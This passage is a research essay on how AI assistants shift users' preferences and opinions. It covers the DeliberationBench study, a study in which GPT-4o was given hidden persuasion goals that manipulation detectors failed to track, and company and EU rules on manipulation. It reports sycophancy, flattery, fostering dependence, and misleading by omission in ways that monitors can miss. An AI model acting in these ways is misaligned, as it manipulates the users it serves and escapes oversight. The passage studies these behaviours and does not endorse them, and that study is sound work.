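Elster's worry that satisfaction gives no guidance applies in practice to AI assistants. Suppose a service stops letting users write alongside it and only delivers finished text. Users' ratings fall from 9 to 4, then recover by a point a month as people get used to the change. The loss adds up to 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 15 points over five months, with no further loss after that. If the change saves the company the equivalent of even one point a month, the savings match the loss after fifteen months. The better people adapt, the less a permanent loss of options lowers their satisfaction scores over time.

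Asking users to compare options rather than rate their satisfaction would catch cases like the tenant's but miss Maya's, because she now prefers finished text. Developers who accept Sen's view would have to measure what users can do, for instance by asking volunteers to write something unaided every few months. On Bruckner's view, it might be enough to ask Maya, when she has no deadline, whether she is glad to have stopped caring about writing. On Khader's view, developers should also ask users which abilities matter to them, rather than decide alone that everyone ought to write.

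Recent writing on AI tends to follow Sen. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) warns that a system can pursue a person's stated goal while gradually reducing their ability to revise it. It proposes that economists ask whether people have meaningful options, understand the consequences, can refuse or leave, can change their aims, and have a say in how the systems around them work. Maya's assistant might do badly on most of these and still keep its five-star rating. But the answers wouldn't show how much an option is worth to someone who no longer wants it, and keeping every option open would leave Maya little time for anything else.

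*The Intercepted Self* (2025) discusses a less visible loss. People use email and maps without understanding how they work, but by using them they still take part in connecting their digital and physical lives. An assistant that acts for them changes that involvement, and may reach their goals more efficiently. If Maya used to form some of her views by drafting, getting the finished report faster could remove that activity, and asking whether she was satisfied with the report wouldn't reveal the loss.

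Researchers could find out whether adaptation is common by comparing people who have good alternatives to an assistant with people who don't, much as Burchardt compared teenagers from different backgrounds. Someone with close friends who comes to prefer an AI listener may have found something that suits them. If the shift toward AI were much larger among isolated people, some of them might have stopped wanting company because they couldn't get it. But isolated people may also gain more from the AI, so researchers would need to check whether those people's preferences changed when they were offered company.

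Young users raise a problem that such comparisons can't easily solve. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) describes another capability-based standard, under which an assistant is beneficial if it expands people's effective opportunities to advance their life plans without paternalism, coercion or deception. It objects that many important decisions arise before a person has settled on a plan. Maya once wanted to write well, so someone can ask what became of that wish. A child who has always had an assistant may never form it, and would then have no earlier preference to compare with the later one and nothing to regret. The child's contentment would probably pass Bruckner's test, though Sen and Nussbaum could still object that the child can't write.

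## Can acceptable influence be told from unacceptable influence?

If neither regret nor contentment reliably shows how an assistant has treated its user, developers need another way to judge its influence. They could look for a formal rule, compare the assistant with a process people already trust, search its messages for manipulation, or write down what it may not do.

### Two stories with one structure

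The argument against a purely formal rule comes from two of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Bob with his conspiracy theories and Diana with her AI trainer. The examples have the same structure and payoffs, yet many people would protect Bob and nudge Diana.

Even if those verdicts are right, a system given only the structure and the payoffs will either convert Bob or leave Diana on the couch. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the structure may not be enough to identify the correct answer in such cases, even if each case has one.

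Someone could reply that the trainer should leave Diana alone too. Carroll and colleagues assume otherwise only for the sake of argument, and they say themselves that the nudging is hard to judge. But this reply works only for people who would condemn every influence with this structure, however favorable the circumstances.

Another reply is that the model leaves too much out. Bob's system misleads him and Diana's doesn't, so an engineer could add a variable that records whether the system misled the person. Carroll and colleagues accept that a fuller description might separate the cases, but doubt that anyone could include everything relevant in practice. An engineer who adds the variable has also already decided that deception matters. The argument therefore shows that somebody has to supply the right verdicts, but leaves open whether a formal rule could express them. Supplying them is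 easy for two short stories, but a social media feed can influence its users' hobbies, travel plans and party loyalties at once, and Carroll and colleagues think it will often be too hard to write one rule that handles every case acceptably.

### Deliberation as the standard

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) takes its standard for acceptable influence from deliberative polling, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed at Stanford in the 1980s. Organisers survey a random, representative sample of citizens about a set of proposals. The citizens then read balanced briefing materials, discuss the proposals in small groups, question competing experts and answer the survey again. By this standard, an AI system's influence on people's views should resemble that of a deliberative poll on the same subject.

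The choice responds to three worries about AI's influence on political opinion: that it will favour one side, have little to do with the truth, and bypass people's own judgement. Talking to people who disagree doesn't obviously belong to any political side. Participants in these polls measurably gain knowledge, and they plausibly change their minds because they recognise good reasons. People can also accept the procedure without first agreeing on which opinions should win. In a separate article, *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt reject the simpler standard of leaving users' views unchanged. A model rewarded for that might stop people from changing their minds even when they wanted to, which would be a form of lock-in.

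The researchers used four American polls from 2019 to 2023, which had 2,460 participants and covered 65 proposals in total. They recruited 4,088 Americans online and asked each person for their views on one group of these proposals, such as tax reform or targets for fossil fuel emissions. They randomly assigned each person to one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. Three quarters of participants discussed the proposals with their model, and a control group discussed travel. The researchers did not tell the models to persuade anyone. Conversations about the proposals lasted ten minutes on average, and then everyone gave their views again.

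About 44% of those who discussed the proposals said the conversation had changed their views. On a scale from 0 to 10, their answers moved by an average of 0.94 points on American policy and 1.30 points on how chatbots should behave. Some of this movement would have happened anyway, since people rarely answer a survey the same way twice, but their answers moved significantly more than the control group's.

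For each proposal, Hewitt and colleagues compared the average change after talking to an AI with the average change in the original poll. The changes tended to go in the same direction, both on American policy (p = 0.02) and on chatbots (p = 0.01). The control group showed no such association (p = 0.46 and 0.26), which suggests that discussing the subject mattered, rather than just using a chatbot. But the control group was only about a third as large, so a real association would have been harder to detect there.

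The standard deviation of people's answers fell by 0.13 in the original polls, but after conversations with AI it rose by 0.11 on American policy and 0.10 on chatbots. The rise was statistically significant, but the difference from the control group fell just short of significance (p = 0.07). The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points in the polls and hardly changed after the AI conversations. Hewitt and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that sycophancy could be responsible, because a chatbot may tell people what they want to hear while a political opponent would not.

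Two influences can change the average opinion by the same amount but have opposite effects on disagreement. Suppose two people rate a proposal 4 and 6. If deliberation moves both to 5.5, the average rises by half a point and the disagreement disappears. If a chatbot leaves the first at 4 and encourages the second to move up to 7, the average rises by the same amount but the disagreement grows. Judged by averages alone, the chatbot would match deliberation exactly.

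The six models influenced people about equally, although participants liked some much more than others. They rated GPT-5 lower than the other models on most measures of how accurate, compelling and enjoyable it was. Users' ratings of a conversation therefore seem to be a poor guide to its influence.

### Why the benchmark is not a training target

Hewitt and colleagues do not want developers to train models to match the polls. A different random sample of citizens might have changed their minds differently, and a model might sometimes influence people better than a poll would, for instance by giving them information the poll's participants never had. Experts also have to choose what goes into the briefing materials, and no choice is free of bias. Kroner Dale and colleagues therefore treat a correlation near or below zero as a warning, but don't treat a perfect correlation as the ideal.

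They also point out that a model could move people in the "right" direction for the wrong reasons, by using faulty arguments or presenting only one side. Training a model to reproduce the shifts in past polls would make this problem worse, because any technique that produced those shifts would be rewarded, including flattery and deception. The benchmark is meant to assess how views change, but it measures where people end up, so someone who came to love jazz in a cult could look the same as someone who learned to love it by listening.

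The benchmark has practical limits as a check. Polls go out of date, and the researchers left out subjects such as immigration because the facts had changed since the last poll. All the data come from the United States, and the ideal of deliberation behind them belongs to a Western liberal tradition that not everyone shares. Running a new experiment for every model would be expensive, so Kroner Dale and colleagues plan to test each new model on simulated users first and recruit real people only if the simulation gives an unusual result.

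### From policy opinions to personal goals

Of the 65 proposals, 36 are about chatbots and the rest are about taxes, benefits, voting and energy. None is about what participants want for their own lives, so it is unclear whether the method could help with a case like Alice's.

An average is informative about policy because everybody is answering the same question about a shared outcome. If balanced discussion makes people more favourable to nuclear power and an assistant makes them less favourable, somebody should find out why. With personal goals, however, the right answer can vary from person to person. Suppose 100 men are unsure whether to adopt a child, and 55 of them would decide to adopt after long discussions with parents, people without children and social workers. An assistant that led 90 of them to adopt would look suspicious, but one that led 55 to adopt would match the standard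 even if some of them were not among the 55 who would have adopted after the discussions.

The method could still be useful where many people face the same choice, such as patients deciding between two treatments. It would expose an assistant that pushed most of its users one way, which is a serious risk when one company advises millions of people. The method would be less useful for Alice. A group of strangers discussing her diet might pressure her to conform, and she may not want to share her medical history with them. No discussion could have replaced what she learned between January and June from living with a strict diet.

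### Detectors of manipulative text

Matching averages don't show what methods an assistant used, so developers might also search its messages for signs of manipulation. Researchers have built several detectors, usually by having a language model judge whether a text contains deception, emotional pressure or other manipulative tactics. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the detectors' results predict how much people's beliefs change.

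Researchers recruited 1,035 people in the United States and Britain. Each person chose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and rated a related statement from 0 to 100. For example, people who chose to talk about loneliness rated the statement that AI can provide emotional support. Participants then exchanged five to ten messages with GPT-4o and rated the statement again. In some conversations, the researchers had given the model a hidden goal. The goal could be prosocial or harmful, such as making the user more dependent on the model. In some, the model also had a profile of the user.

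Shen and colleagues then ran the earlier detectors' prompts on every conversation and compared nine resulting scores with how far people's ratings had moved in either direction. Eight of the correlations were between −0.05 and 0.04, too close to zero to distinguish from chance. The ninth score, a general rating of how persuasive the conversation was, had a correlation of 0.137, which accounts for about 2% of the variation in how far people's ratings moved.

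The researchers also asked four language models to predict each person's second rating from the conversation and the first rating. The correlations between predicted and actual changes ranged from 0.38 to 0.46. Knowing the first rating gave the models an advantage, because someone who starts at 95, for example, has little room to go up. The best model's predictions were off by 14.3 points on average. Ratings moved by nearly 16 points on average, so predicting no change for anyone would have been only slightly less accurate. Adding information about participants' personalities and backgrounds did not consistently help.

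Shen and colleagues stress that finding deceptive language is a different task from predicting its effect, so the results don't show that the detectors fail to find it. Some of the movement in people's ratings was probably random, and no detector could predict this. The study measured beliefs immediately after a conversation, so it can't show whether the changes lasted or whether anyone came to want something different.

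Even so, the finding matters for monitoring. A company that counts flagged messages can learn how often its model writes manipulatively, but it shouldn't treat the count as a measure of how much the model changes people. Sharma and colleagues' ratings of Claude conversations call for the same caution, because they rate only the potential for distortion. A low count isn't necessarily reassuring either. When Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks of smoking, every sentence it wrote could still have been true and friendly, so a monitor would have to notice the omission.

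Shen and colleagues conclude that developers should audit the effect on people's beliefs rather than only look for manipulative tactics. Such audits would fill a gap, but the size of a change doesn't show whether the influence was acceptable. A clear explanation of compound interest might move a user's view of saving by 40 points, and a lie that the user sees through is wrong even if it doesn't change their view at all. Developers therefore need evidence about both the method and the effect, and a standard for judging them.

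Shen and colleagues' taxonomy separates whether something is manipulation from whether it is wrong. Signs of manipulation include hidden aims, exploiting a person's weaknesses and tailoring to the individual. Whether it is wrong depends on whether it benefits the user, how vulnerable they are, whether they can reverse the resulting action and how much more power the other side has. These considerations could help separate Bob's case from Diana's, but they can also conflict. For example, a hidden nudge may be good for society but still paternalistic towards the person it steers away from a considered choice.

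### The rules developers and lawmakers have written

Companies and governments have acted without a settled theory. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, describes the values and behaviour the company wants from its Claude models and is used in training them. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) has a similar role for its models. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which is binding law, has prohibited certain manipulative AI practices since February 2025.

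| | Whose preferences or interests count | Influence it bars or discourages |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's constitution | The user's immediate desires, final goals and long-term wellbeing, and the reliance they would endorse on reflection | Manipulation, flattery, fostering isolation, and encouraging engagement or reliance against the user's interest |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | The instructions of OpenAI, developers and users, in a set order, and the user's own goals and decisions | Steering users with an agenda, including by selective emphasis or omission |
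| EU AI Act, Article 5 | No particular set of preferences, but the decision the person would otherwise have made | Subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that impair informed decisions and are likely to cause significant harm |

Anthropic's document comes closest to addressing changing preferences, because it separates what users ask for now from their deeper aims and long-term flourishing. It offers no formula for weighing these against each other, since it generally favours good judgement over strict rules. It tells Claude to respect users' right to make decisions about their own lives. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude may voice its concerns but should try to fix it as asked. By analogy, Alice's assistant would mention her earlier instruction and then order the burger. Soothing her for months so that she stopped worrying would be harder to defend,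 because the document lists enabling unhealthy patterns among the things people recognise as corrosive.

The standard for reliance is whether the person would endorse it on reflection. Anthropic gives the example of someone who asks for code and may not want to learn to write it. Anthropic adds that the situation is different if the person has said they want to improve their own abilities. Maya wanted to write well at first, and if she had told her assistant so, it would have had a reason to offer her practice. A year later, she might reflect carefully and endorse relying on it completely, because she no longer has that ambition. The standard doesn't specify whether to use the judgment she would have reached at first or the one she would reach a year later.

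OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* listed "Don't try to change anyone's mind" among the default behaviours in the first draft. Taken literally, that default resembles the constrained rule that forbids any influence on a person's state of mind. By February 2025, OpenAI focused more on how models influence users. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes models that help users make their own best decisions, avoid steering them with an agenda, try to understand their goals and give critical feedback when appropriate. According to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update*, developers may adjust a model's style or give it a specialised role, but may not present it as neutral while secretly promoting an agenda.

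A ban on hidden agendas clearly covers a shop that tells its chatbot to praise one brand while posing as impartial. It fits less well when the influence comes from training. Nobody at OpenAI set out to make GPT-4o flatter people in April 2025, and an assistant that learned to soothe Alice because soothing earned good ratings would have no agenda that anyone had written down. The Model Spec's chain of command ranks conflicting instructions by who gave them. Alice gave both of hers, so the ranking can't decide between them without a further rule, such as following the most recent one, which would make it hard for her to bind her later self.

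The European provision is narrower than either company's document. It applies to techniques that have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead to a decision the person would not otherwise have made, and must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A separate prohibition covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. Neither prohibition would probably cover the man whose assistant steered him from the guitar to the piano, because he suffered no significant harm. If Alice's assistant soothed her using only true statements, the first prohibition might not apply to it either, even if her health suffered, because the technique may not count as manipulative or deceptive.

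The high threshold is sensible for a law with heavy penalties, since a lower one could cover advertising, teaching and ordinary advice. But it leaves the companies' own rules to govern most gradual changes in what people want, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to its constitution.

The law also refers to the decision a person would otherwise have made, which again raises the problem of estimating uninfluenced preferences. A regulator may find it easier to prove what technique a company used, for instance from the instructions it gave its model, than to prove that the technique changed a particular person's decision. If the model learned the technique in training, though, there may be no such instructions.
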